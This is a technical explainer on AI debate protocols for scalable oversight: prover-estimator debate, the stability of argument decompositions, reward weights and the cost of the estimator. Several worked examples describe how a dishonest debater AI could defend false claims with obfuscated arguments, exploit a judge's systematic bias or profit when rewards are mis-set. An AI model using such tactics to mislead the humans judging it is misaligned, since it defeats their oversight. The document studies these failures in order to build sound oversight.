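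There is little room for improvement. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those before it, has at most 2ᵏ places where he could look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, he must be able to look at any of them, so 2ᵏ must be at least n. For a million-bit input, that means reading at least 20 bits. A judge who picks bits at random and accepts an error rate of one in three would still need at least log₂(n) − 3 bits. A proof that some problem in P required log₂(n) + 6 bits would show that its circuits need at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n gates, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such a proof to be hard to find.

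The paper assumes all-powerful debaters and lists debaters with limited power as an open problem, but the circuit construction doesn't need that assumption. Alice has to evaluate s gates, and Bob has to evaluate the same gates and look for the first difference. A liar with unlimited power still loses, for the same reason as in the Fermat example. Unlimited power matters for the paper's more general result on PSPACE, where the debaters must play a perfect debate of the 2018 kind before Alice writes out the judge's computation. In that debate, Bob may again have no feasible way to find the flaw.

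The 23-bit figure also leaves out human judgement, because every gate performs fixed logic. If a step is a question to a person, the judge has to read the whole question, and if people disagree about the answer, surveying them adds more work.

### Whether Bob is needed

Even when the honest side can write out its whole argument, the judge may still need a second AI system to check it. Computer scientists have long known how a weak judge can check a powerful machine's computation without an opponent, but those methods require a full mathematical description of every step. They fail when some steps are questions to a human whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

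Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, try to recover them for this setting. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The objection about ability doesn't apply to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side only needs enough power to run the procedure. The objection about truthfulness is more serious, because the debate theorems show that honesty is the better strategy for whichever side is right, but not that training produces a debater who follows it.

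Their own protocols use one AI system and work if the procedure's result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers is wrong. The judge can then check a random selection of the answers. The version that needs the fewest human answers assumes that a dishonest system has limited computing power. The number it needs is proportional to 1/ε, so on the order of a hundred if the procedure tolerates 1% of wrong answers. This tolerance differs from the K-Lipschitz condition, which limits the effect of small shifts in every answer but not the effect of a few completely wrong answers.

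No such protocol can cover every procedure. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the result depends on a million human answers and one wrong answer would change it, a judge without an opposing debater to help would have to check them all. When the answers are certain, Bob can point to the wrong one and the judge checks only that. This advantage disappears when the answers are uncertain, because a procedure that depends on every answer has a K of about T.

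### The length of the argument

All of these results require an honest debater who can produce the complete argument, with every step in a form that a person could check given enough time. Debate lets the judge check one step instead of the whole argument, but the debaters still have to work out every step. Barnes and Christiano found essentially the same limit in 2020.

Shorter arguments can fail the requirement too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very capable AI systems may carry out computations that take polynomial time but have no polynomial-length transcript that a human could verify. A neural network that predicts the shape of a protein is a possible example. Alice could write out all the network's arithmetic, and Bob could check it, but the debate would establish only what the network's output was, not whether the prediction is right. A person could not recognize any of the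 multiplications in the transcript as a reason to believe the prediction.

Even a complete transcript relies on human judgement. If most people would answer a question wrongly, an honest Alice has to predict the wrong answer, and the judge will confirm it. The K-Lipschitz condition protects the result against small errors spread over all the answers, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are badly wrong on some questions. They also leave open whether an intermediate model could exist in which the honest debater always has a feasible strategy but nobody needs to be able to write out the whole argument.

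## When is it enough to check a few parts of an argument?

When Alice can't write out her whole argument, she has to defend it piece by piece. In the factoring example, this left Bob almost no chance of finding a single hidden flaw, but other arguments give him much better odds. Li and colleagues imagine an AI system that claims, during a social science research project, that a statistical assumption is reasonable. Suppose people would accept this claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 of the papers meet both conditions, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without having read any of them, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking one she is wrong about.

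If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers pass, she might be wrong about only one, and Bob's chance would fall to one in 50. The papers and the rule are the same as before, but it takes fewer mistakes to change the conclusion.

### Splitting a question into parts

Alice's list of papers is a decomposition, and "a majority of them" is its aggregator, the rule that turns the answers to the parts into the answer to the whole. The debaters and the judge agree on this rule before the debate starts. If a question about a single paper is still too big for the judge, Alice splits it again. All the possible splits form a decomposition tree, with the original question at the top and the judge's questions, the leaves, at the bottom. If each split produces q questions (the tree's width) and there are d levels of splitting (its depth), the tree has q^d leaves. Nobody has to write out the whole tree,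 because Alice splits only the questions that Bob picks.

The judge must be able to see that each split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the parts give the correct answer to the whole. Otherwise, Alice could defend a false claim with true statements. When she claimed that 91 was prime, she could have said that it has no factor from 2 to 6 and none from 8 to 9. Both statements are true, but they leave out 7, which is a factor. Similarly, she could choose 99 papers that mostly agree with her from a literature of 500.

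Li and colleagues therefore let the aggregator reject a split, and Alice loses immediately if it rejects hers. It may reject some valid splits because their validity is hard to see, but this does little harm as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. Judging whether a split is valid can be hard. Anyone can see that the ranges 2 to 5 and 6 to 9 cover every whole number from 2 to 9, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a majority of published papers settles a statistical question.

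An honest Alice must also be able to find the splits and answer every part that Bob may pick. A decomposition that allows this is called solvable. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it A-provable, where A is the set of strategies available to Alice. They require a single strategy that correctly answers the original question, every part at every level and every leaf, on all but a small share of the questions that come up in training.

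A tree with three levels and 99 parts per split has 970,299 leaves, and Alice must be able to answer any of them. But in one debate she answers only 99 parts at each level, or 297 in total.

Solvability isn't enough by itself. Suppose Alice honestly claims that a large number is prime and defends the claim by listing intervals that contain no factor. Her decomposition is solvable, because a primality test tells her that none of the intervals contains one. But a dishonest Alice can use the same list to defend a composite number almost as well.

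### How far errors spread

Stability measures how much damage small errors in the parts can do to the whole. Let a₁, …, a_q be the correct answers to the parts, and let M be the aggregator. Now replace these answers with random ones, z₁, …, z_q, each of which has a small chance of being wrong. The decomposition has stability ρ if errors of probability ε in each part change the result with probability at most ρε. In symbols:

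if P(zᵢ ≠ aᵢ) ≤ ε for every part i, then P(M(z) ≠ M(a)) ≤ ρε.

An argument is stable if ρ is small. The condition has to hold however the errors are related, whether they occur independently, always together or never together.

With 66 supporting papers and ε at 1%, the most damaging pattern has every answer right about 96.1% of the time. The other 3.9% of the time, 17 of the 66 answers, chosen at random, are wrong. Each answer is wrong only 1% of the time, because it is among the 17 in about a quarter of those cases. But the conclusion changes 3.9% of the time, so ρ is about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, the most damaging pattern has exactly one wrong answer, chosen at random, 50% of the time. Each answer is still wrong only 1% of the time, but the conclusion changes 50% of the time, so ρ is 50.

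Li and colleagues use the fact that this number is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. According to *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026), Tal introduced the fractional version in 2013. A block is a set of parts, and it is sensitive if changing all the answers in it at once changes the result. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight:

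maximize Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each part i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes it as packing as much weight as possible into the sensitive blocks without exceeding the limit on any part. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes that if the weights can only be 0 or 1, the maximum total is ordinary block sensitivity, the largest number of sensitive blocks that fit without overlapping. With 66 supporting papers, three groups of 17 fit, and the 15 papers left over are too few for a fourth. Fractional weights make use of the leftover papers and raise the total to 3.9.

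It is easy to see why the largest total weight is the same as ρ. Suppose a pattern of errors gets exactly the parts in block B wrong with probability ε × w_B. The limit on the weights ensures that each part is wrong with probability at most ε, and the result changes with probability ε times the total weight. The same calculation works in reverse, since anyone can turn a pattern of errors into permitted weights by dividing its probabilities by ε. The most damaging pattern of errors therefore corresponds to the heaviest packing. (This assumes that ε is small enough for the probabilities to add up to no more than 1.)

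### How Bob chooses what to check

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, which approaches the same number from the other side. Here the dual puts weights on the parts. Give each part i a weight tᵢ, and require that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1:

minimize Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the parts in B add up to at least 1.

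By a standard theorem, the smallest total in the dual equals the largest total in the original program, so both are ρ.

Bob chooses one part to check, picking each with probability proportional to its dual weight. If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change the result, so the parts she got wrong form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the parts add up to ρ, so Bob picks a wrong part with probability at least 1/ρ.

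Bob can work all of this out by looking at Alice's answers and how the aggregator combines them into a conclusion, without knowing whether any of the answers is right.

Bob picks each of the 66 papers with equal probability when they all count equally, but in other cases the weights matter. Suppose a claim requires one large trial to be sound and at least 50 of 99 smaller studies to agree, and Alice says the trial is sound and 66 of the studies agree. The trial has weight 1 and each of the 66 studies has weight 1/17, so ρ is about 4.9. Bob picks the trial about 20% of the time and each study about 1.2% of the time. If he picked evenly among the 67, he would look at the trial only 1.5% of the time, and Alice could lie about it with little risk of being caught.

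### Counting how many parts must be true

An arbitrary rule for 99 parts could have more sensitive blocks than any computer could list, since there are 2⁹⁹ possible blocks. But simple rules have a formula. Suppose a claim is true if at least t of its q parts are true, and Alice says that m of them are. Her errors can change the result only if she is wrong about at least s = m − t + 1 of those m parts.

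Give each of the m parts a weight of 1/s and give the others no weight. Every sensitive block contains at least s of the m parts, so its weights add up to at least 1. The total is m/s, which means that ρ can't be larger than that. It can't be smaller either, because a pattern of errors that hits s of the m parts at random, as in the example with 17 papers, changes the result m/s times as often as it gets any given part wrong. Therefore

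ρ = m/(m − t + 1).

If Alice claims that fewer than t parts are true, the same reasoning applies to the q − m parts she says are false, and ρ = (q − m)/(t − m). When t = 1, a single true part is enough to make the whole true. If Alice claims that the whole is true in this case, ρ is 1 however many parts she says are true. This matters for claims that something exists.

The table applies the formula to 99 parts. The last column is ρ³, roughly the number of debates needed to catch a false claim in a tree with three levels.

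| Rule | Parts Alice says are true | Mistakes needed to change the result | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 of 99 | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| At least 50 of 99 | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| At least 50 of 99 | 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 16,581 |
| At least 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

The number of debates needed grows this way because Bob has to pick a false part at every level. If he picks one at the top, Alice must defend it by splitting it into new parts, and he has to pick a false one again. With three levels, his chance of succeeding is at least 1/ρ³. Li and colleagues round ρ for a two-thirds majority to 4, which makes his chance at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 300 debates then give him a 99% chance of catching a false claim at least once. Each debate ends with one question to the judge, so a tree with 970,299 leaves takes about 300 human answers.

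If Alice claims that 50 of the 99 parts are true at each level, Bob's chance may be as low as one in 125,000. If all 99 parts have to be true, his chance may be one in 970,299, no better than if he picked a leaf at random.

The levels don't all need the same ρ, because the chances multiply. Suppose a claim depends on ten conditions that must all hold, and each condition rests on two levels of evidence with 66 of 99 parts in favor. Then ρ is 10 at the top level and 3.9 at each of the other two, and the product is about 151, while the tree has 98,010 leaves. So checking a few parts can still be enough when every part of one level must hold, if that level has few parts.

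### Why evidence and proofs differ

Under a majority rule, ρ depends on the share of parts that Alice says are true, and hardly at all on how many parts there are. It is 4.0 when she says that 666 of 999 papers are in favor, and almost the same for 66 of 99. If the share is a, then ρ is roughly a/(a − ½), which gives 6 at 60%, 11 at 55% and 51 at 51%. Alice can therefore add ten times as much evidence without making Bob's task harder, as long as the share stays the same.

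If every step of a proof has to be right, however, ρ equals the number of steps, so a flaw is ten times harder to find in a proof with ten times as many steps. Splitting the proof more gradually doesn't help. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps and Alice claims only that the first half and the second half are both correct. For that split ρ is 2, because both halves must be right. But she needs ten such splits to get down to a single step, and their ρ values multiply to 2¹⁰, which is 1,024, the number of steps in the proof.

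This is why factoring was a bad case for Bob. The claim that a number has no factors is true only if no interval contains one, so each split into two has ρ = 2, and the splitting continues for about a thousand levels.

The protocols of Chen and colleagues don't use debate, but they require that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Li and colleagues show that this requirement is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every answer gets the same weight. If a procedure gives the same result whenever fewer than 1% of the answers are wrong, its ρ is at most 100, however many answers it uses.

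### Should a debate demand stable arguments?

Stability matters because people's judgements are imprecise. Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of 100 judgements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, at least one judgement is wrong 63% of the time. If the errors never coincide, one judgement is always wrong, so the conclusion could fail every time. If the conclusion instead depends on what a majority of 99 papers find, and 66 are in favor, the same 1% error rate makes it fail at most 3.9% of the time. Both Li and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and would fail if one were slightly off.

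When scientists combine many studies, they typically run a similar test called a sensitivity analysis, in which they leave out one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. Stability is a stricter test. If 51 of 99 papers support a claim, one mistake doesn't change the majority, but two do, and ρ is still 25.5.

However, even a low ρ doesn't make a deep argument reliable. In the worst case, errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so if ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, a 1% error rate at the leaves could change the final answer 64% of the time. That would require an extremely damaging arrangement of errors, and independent errors would do almost no harm. But people often make the same mistakes, so we shouldn't assume their errors are independent.

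The stability requirement excludes some good arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback, even for questions where Alice can answer every part but every split she can compute is unstable.

Long mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that can be reliable but unsuitable for this kind of debate. Fuzzy judgements are hardly a problem for them, because people and computers can check each step almost without error. If the chance of a mistake in each step is one in a billion, a proof with a thousand steps is wrong with probability at most one in a million, despite its ρ of 1,000. But Bob still has difficulty finding the flaw in a false proof.

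In some of these cases, Alice can write out the whole argument, such as a proof or a contract in which every clause has to be right, and use the debate over a complete transcript instead. So the only arguments we lose by requiring stability are those that are too long to write out and in which every step matters.

A claim can also be delicate in itself. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are correct and support the statistical assumption, Alice's claim about the majority is true, but counting papers can't make it stable. She could defend a weaker claim, such as that at least 40 of the papers support the assumption, for which ρ is 50/11, or about 4.5. This helps only if the judge thinks 40 papers are enough.

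The same trade-off arises in software. One wrong line can break a program, so "every line is right" is an unstable claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should provide reliable tests, so that the evidence as a whole is convincing even if Bob doubts that any single test is enough. This is more stable, but a program that passes almost all its tests may still have a rare and serious bug, so the judge has to decide whether "it passes most of these tests" is a valid reason to accept "it works". Alice can often gain stability by loosening the connection between the parts and the whole, but this makes it harder for the judge to decide whether the split is valid.

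### The corrected definition

The definition of stability above, in which each part is wrong with probability at most ε, replaces the original, which caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report this in a footnote to the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the new version, found and fixed the error.

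The two definitions place different limits on the errors. The 2026 definition uses marginal probabilities, so it limits the chance that a given part is wrong when considered by itself. The 2025 definition used conditional probabilities. It put the parts in order and limited the chance that each one was wrong given the answers to all the parts before it:

P(zᵢ ≠ aᵢ, given z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) < ε for every part i and every possible sequence of earlier answers.

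Suppose the first answer is wrong 1% of the time, and the second is wrong exactly when the first is. Each answer is wrong 1% of the time, so the 2026 definition includes this pattern. The 2025 definition excluded it, because once the first answer is wrong, the second is certain to be wrong. Any errors that meet the 2025 conditional limit also meet the 2026 marginal limit, so the new definition covers every pattern the old one did and adds those in which errors occur together. Since these do the most damage, fewer arguments count as stable under the new definition.

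Under the 2025 definition, errors are never more likely to occur together than if they were independent. For 66 of 99 papers at an error rate of 1%, the chance of 17 errors at once is therefore less than one in a billion billion. Under the 2026 definition, the conclusion can change 3.9% of the time in the same case.

In the 2025 version, ρ was always below 1, and the main theorem used a value of ½, so errors would at least halve from one level to the next. Under the corrected definition, ρ is never below 1, so errors can at best stay the same size as they pass up the tree. The reason is that if some combination of wrong answers can change the result, that exact combination might occur with probability ε, and the result then changes with probability ε too.

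The change also undermines a method in the 2025 version for making arguments stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Alice could use majority votes to stabilise any argument that people could check in polynomial time, if she could back every human judgement with enough independent evidence. The amount of evidence she needed grew exponentially with the depth of the tree. The method came from John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable components.

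Under the 2026 definition, voting within each step doesn't lower the ρ of a chain of steps. Suppose ten steps must all be right, which gives a ρ of 10. If Alice backs each step with five studies that all agree, and requires three of the five to be right, each step contributes 5/3 and the total rises to about 17. The extra evidence does help if errors are independent, but the definition doesn't assume independence.

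The corrected definition needs no assumption about where the evidence comes from, because the new ρ depends only on the aggregator and the answers. The 2025 recipe worked only if the pieces of evidence were independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that nobody could confirm this just by questioning the human judge. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers pass and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 fail. Bob has the same one in four chance of picking one of the 17 whether they made separate mistakes or all relied on the same faulty data.

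## How can a debater win without knowing where the flaw is?

When Alice's argument is stable, Bob can catch a false claim fairly often by picking parts at random. This doesn't work in the factoring example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an early idea for such cases, which is to let Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims.

If Alice says that none of her ranges contains a factor, she implies that she can tell whether a range contains one. So Bob multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. If the copy wrongly says that a range contains no factor, Bob may continue the debate about his own number. Because he knows its factors, he can pick a range that contains one at every split until the judge finds a factor. If the copy says "I don't know", he has to go back to the original number.

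To do this, Bob needs a trapdoor, a way to create a question and its answer together even though he couldn't work out the answer from the question alone. The copy must also be unable to tell his question from those that come up in real debates. If Bob's primes were noticeably the wrong size, the copy could answer "I don't know" about his numbers and stay confident about all the others.

Some kinds of question have no trapdoor. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of digits that nobody can predict without computing it. Suppose each of Alice's sub-questions is whether adding something to a given text would make its hash all zeros. Bob can't make up a text and a suitable addition, because finding even one such pair is hard. If each sub-question had its own target instead of zeros, he could choose the text and the addition first, compute the hash, and use that as the target.

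A reader of the post asked why the copy wouldn't always say "I don't know", since it would notice that it didn't have the factors. One of the writers replied that these answers could count as evidence against Alice, but only if Bob's questions were about as hard as hers, and that they didn't know how to make this condition precise in a useful way. By then they had found a different protocol.

### Giving odds instead of choosing a part

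In older debate protocols, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. In the new protocol described in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), he only estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find a flaw in his estimates. If neither can locate the mistake in an obfuscated argument, this now counts against Alice instead of Bob.

The corrected rules, from the July 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, are as follows:

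1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw, which neither debater controls, turns his probability into a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. Then she splits the claim into q parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
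4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each part true or false, and the aggregator works out what this means for the whole claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the current claim and keeps the probability Bob gave it. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there have been d splits.
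6. The judge decides whether the last part is true, and Alice gains or loses in the same way.

From step 2 onwards, Alice's payment in each round is

weight × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability),

where the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The weights grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ is the stability bound that Alice's arguments are supposed to meet. The judge's verdict in the last round has a weight of 1, the round before it 1/ρ, and so on back to the first payment, which is 1/ρ^(d+1).

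The comparison in step 4 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. If Bob first says that a claim is probably false and then gives probabilities for its parts that imply it is probably true, Alice can gain from the difference, provided she predicted it. In the last round, the evidence for the remaining part comes from cross-examining a fresh copy of Alice.

### One false part in four

Suppose Alice claims that a large composite number is prime and splits the possible factors into four ranges. Her claim is true only if none of the ranges contains a factor. One of them does, but neither debater has any idea which. Assume the judge can settle a whole range, so the example needs only one split. The ρ for this rule is 4, so the payments have weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

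Bob runs a primality test and says that the probability of the number being prime is 0. Alice has said "prime", so she doesn't get the first 1/16. After seeing the four ranges, Bob says that exactly one of Alice's statements is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every draw from these probabilities makes the whole claim false, which agrees with his earlier 0, so Alice gets nothing from the consistency check either.

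She now picks a range, which Bob thinks is free of factors with probability 3/4. If she says that this is too low, she gains 1/4 in three cases out of four, when the judge finds no factor, and loses 3/4 in the remaining case. On average she gets nothing:

(3/4 × 1/4) − (1/4 × 3/4) = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. If she had truthfully called the number composite, she would have agreed with Bob and earned 1/16. Under the older rules, in which Bob had to choose the range himself, she would have won three debates out of four with her false claim.

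Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of parts, not just four separate estimates. If the draw gave each range an independent 1/4 chance of containing a factor, it would put no factor in any of them (3/4)⁴ of the time, or about 32%. That contradicts Bob's statement that the number is certainly composite. If Alice expected this, she would say "too low" and earn about 0.079 on average from the consistency check, more than the 0.0625 she gets for telling the truth.

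### When Bob is the liar

A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when the number is prime. He says that the probability is 0, and that exactly one of the four ranges has a factor. As before, Alice loses the first payment and gains nothing from the consistency check. But now none of the ranges has a factor, so she can pick any of them, say that Bob's 3/4 is too low, and gain 1/4 when the judge agrees. She would have gained only 1/16 from an honest Bob, so Bob loses more by lying than he saves.

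This works because the weights grow fast enough to keep up with Bob's shrinking errors. Let e₁ be the error in his first probability and e₂ the largest error in his probabilities for the parts. An honest Alice always picks the part with the largest error. Stability means that errors of e₂ in the parts can change the whole at most ρe₂ of the time. So in a round of weight w, Alice gains at least w(e₁ − ρe₂) on average, and in the next round, of weight ρw, at least ρw(e₂ − ρe₃). When she adds up all the rounds, each term cancels part of the one before:

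w(e₁ − ρe₂) + ρw(e₂ − ρe₃) + … + ρ^d × w × e_(d+1) = w × e₁.

The weight w of the first split is 1/ρ^d, so Alice gains at least e₁/ρ^d. Bob's lie at the start reduces her first reward by only e₁/ρ^(d+1), which is ρ times less. Bob therefore does best against an honest Alice by being honest, and she then gets exactly 1/ρ^(d+1). This argument holds however much computing power Bob has.

The method works only if ρ is at least as large as the argument's real sensitivity. Suppose the developers have set the payments for ρ = 2, and Alice makes a true claim. She splits it into four parts, then splits each part into four, and so on for ten rounds, which gives 1,048,576 final parts. Every part must hold for the claim to be true. Bob says that exactly one of the final parts is false, without saying which. His estimates are off by 1 for the whole claim, 1/4 for each part after the first split, 1/16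 after the second, and about one in a million at the end. They agree with each other at every level, so the consistency checks never pay Alice anything. She gains only about a millionth of a point, from the judge.

She would have earned 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048, with an honest Bob. With the lying Bob, she can earn the same amount by giving the wrong answer, because his first draw will agree with her. The wrong answer therefore pays her about 500 times as much as the right one.

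The developers could set the rewards for ρ = 4 instead, and Bob would no longer gain from his lie. But the reward for honesty would then be only 1/4¹¹, or about one in four million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before the rewards carry a useful signal. That is about a thousand debates at ρ = 2 and a million at ρ = 4, which is as many as there are final parts.

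In the first version of the protocol, from 2025, Bob estimated the parts one after another, each time assuming that he knew the answers to the earlier ones, and the weights had to more than double every round. As in the later version, the weights grew so that Alice could recover all her losses whenever Bob stopped lying or the judge stepped in.

### How Bob finds estimates that Alice can't beat

The four ranges were an easy case because equal odds were the right estimate. In general, Alice may have partial knowledge, such as which file is more likely to contain bugs, and she will choose her splits to exploit it. The hard part of the proof is showing that Bob can always match what she knows without computing much more than she does.

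Bob doesn't need to know which parts are true, as long as he has probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt this standard from earlier work on forecasting by Dwork and colleagues. A test takes a question, the answers to its parts and Bob's probabilities as input. It is run many times on the real answers, then many times on answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. Bob's probabilities are good enough if the two average results differ by less than some small δ for every test that Alice could run. For example, if somebody has hidden a coin under one of four cups, a probability of 1/4 for each cup meets this standard for anyone who can't see through the cups.

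Bob starts by giving every combination of answers equal odds. If one of Alice's tests can distinguish his estimates from the truth by δ or more, that test also shows the direction of the error, and Bob shifts his estimates slightly to reduce it. The search for a successful test then starts again. This is online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess through small corrections. A known bound on its speed limits the number of corrections to an amount proportional to 2^q/δ², however many tests Alice has, and after that no test succeeds.

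Bob's final strategy consists of these corrections. To produce an estimate, he starts from equal odds and applies them one by one, running Alice's strategy each time to compute the test. His calculation therefore already includes anything she could use to spot an error, and he needs some multiple of her computing power.

So Alice can't make money in any round. The consistency check compares Bob's estimate of a claim with what his estimates of the parts imply about it. As far as Alice can tell, both are within δ of the truth on average, so any difference she could predict between them is at most 2δ. That leaves only the first payment, which she gets about as often as her answer is correct. This reasoning doesn't require that her argument be stable or that she can answer the parts she has proposed.

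Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, however, because every correction requires a comparison with the real answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a Bob of moderate size exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find him. Training would have to find him, or a debater as good, by rewarding Bob for debates he wins.

The construction also relies on Bob having access to whatever Alice knows. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that he and his colleagues assume both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. Irving thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if Bob can also see her reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

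Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that the judge might have a systematic bias, such as rating any claim that sounds negative as improbable. Bob can predict this bias, but it may make the judge's answers about the parts contradict the judge's answer about the whole. Alice chooses the parts, so she can steer the debate to a point where Bob must either disagree with the judge or contradict himself. Irving called this a big issue. He thinks some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but if the whole tree of human judgements leads to a bad answer, a faster way of evaluating the tree won't fix it.

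### What the main theorem promises

Theorem 6.1 covers questions for which both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof of polynomial length that someone could check with the judge's help. Alice doesn't need to write the proof out. She only has to answer questions about pieces of it. The theorem has two halves:

- *Completeness.* Suppose Alice can answer every part of a ρ-stable decomposition, except on a small share of questions. Then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on nearly every question, against any Bob whatsoever.
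- *Soundness.* For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payment over all the questions to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. The margin η can be as small as the developers like, but Bob's size grows with 1/η².

For example, with ρ = 2 and three splits, an Alice who is always honest earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. If she answers only 80% of the questions correctly, a good Bob holds her to 0.05 plus η. The developers can therefore judge the training by her average payment, but only if Bob plays well. If the payment then stays near 0.0625, nearly all her answers are correct. Against a weak Bob, she might earn the same amount by fooling him.

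Only the completeness guarantee requires the argument to be stable, so Alice loses with an unstable argument even if it is true. The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, because a dishonest Bob can respond to a true one exactly as an honest Bob would respond to a false one.

In the comments on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it shouldn't change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes's reasons were that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated had always been a way to get soundness, and that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from the 2020 post.

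Her criticism is fair for those examples. The protocol adds a rule that rejects such arguments but still lets stable ones win, because Bob loses more than he gains from an unfounded suspicion about a stable argument.

### What Bob's estimates cost

Even a moderate number of parts makes Bob enormous. In the proof, his size is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. The exponential factor arises because he has to give a probability for all 2^q combinations of answers. The number of corrections also grows with 2^q, and so does the work needed for each. With three parts, 2^(3q) is 512. With ten, it is about a billion. A literature of 99 papers, all in a single split, would give 2²⁹⁷, a number with 90 digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accordingly treat q as a small constant.

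The margin η adds another large factor to Bob's size. It has to be small compared with the reward for honesty, 1/ρ^(d+1), or Alice could be wrong quite often without losing noticeably. To detect an Alice who is wrong on a share ε of the questions, the developers need η to be about ε/ρ^(d+1). Bob's size includes a factor of 1/η², so this multiplies it by about ρ^(2(d+1))/ε².

The table shows the two large factors for arguments with ten levels, where Alice says at each split that all the parts are true. The last column gives the number of final parts, which is roughly the work needed to write out the whole argument.

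| Rule at each split | 2^(3q) | ρ | ρ^(2(d+1)) | Final parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 64 | 2 | 4.2 million | 1,024 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 512 | 1.5 | 7,500 | 59,049 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 32,768 | 1.67 | 76,000 | 9.8 million |
| At least 6 of 10 | 1.1 billion | 2 | 4.2 million | 10 billion |

In every row, the product of the two factors exceeds the number of final parts, even before counting n, d² and ε. At this depth, Alice would need less computation to write out the whole argument and use the debate over a complete transcript.

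In a deep enough argument, Bob can be smaller than the full argument, but only if ρ² is less than q, because each extra level multiplies Bob's size by ρ² and the number of final parts by q. The last three rules in the table meet this condition, but the rule that every part must hold never does, because its ρ equals q. For the two-out-of-three rule, with a question of 1,000 bits and ε at 1%, Bob becomes smaller than the full argument only after more than 100 levels, when the tree has far more parts than any computer could list.

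These figures come from a bound on one particular construction (with its constant factor taken as 1), and a trained Bob might need much less. A language model can state a probability without replaying a list of corrections, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, or sampling several answers. They leave open whether such a Bob has to be large. So far, the theorem shows that the computation needed is polynomial when q is fixed, and that the method saves computation only on very large problems.

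### A promise about averages, with Alice moving first

In the example with four ranges, Alice gained nothing on average from her false claim. But in three out of four cases, she picked a range without a factor and came out 1/4 ahead. If she always picks the last range, she comes out ahead every time they debate a number whose factor is in the first range, however often they repeat the debate. Bob's estimates are right only across many numbers, some of which have their factor in the last range.

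Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge may not be able to tell who is right on a given question. They prove that the debaters' rewards favor correct answers on average across the training questions. They believe that averaging of this kind is unavoidable, but leave open how to make this precise.

Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. He needs to know which tests she might use against him, so the proof fixes her strategy before constructing his. Game theorists call the corresponding solution a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader, here Alice, commits to the strategy that does best once the follower, Bob, has chosen his best reply to it. If Alice later switches to a new way of splitting claims, she may be able to exploit an estimate that was good enough against her old strategy, so Bob has to adapt.

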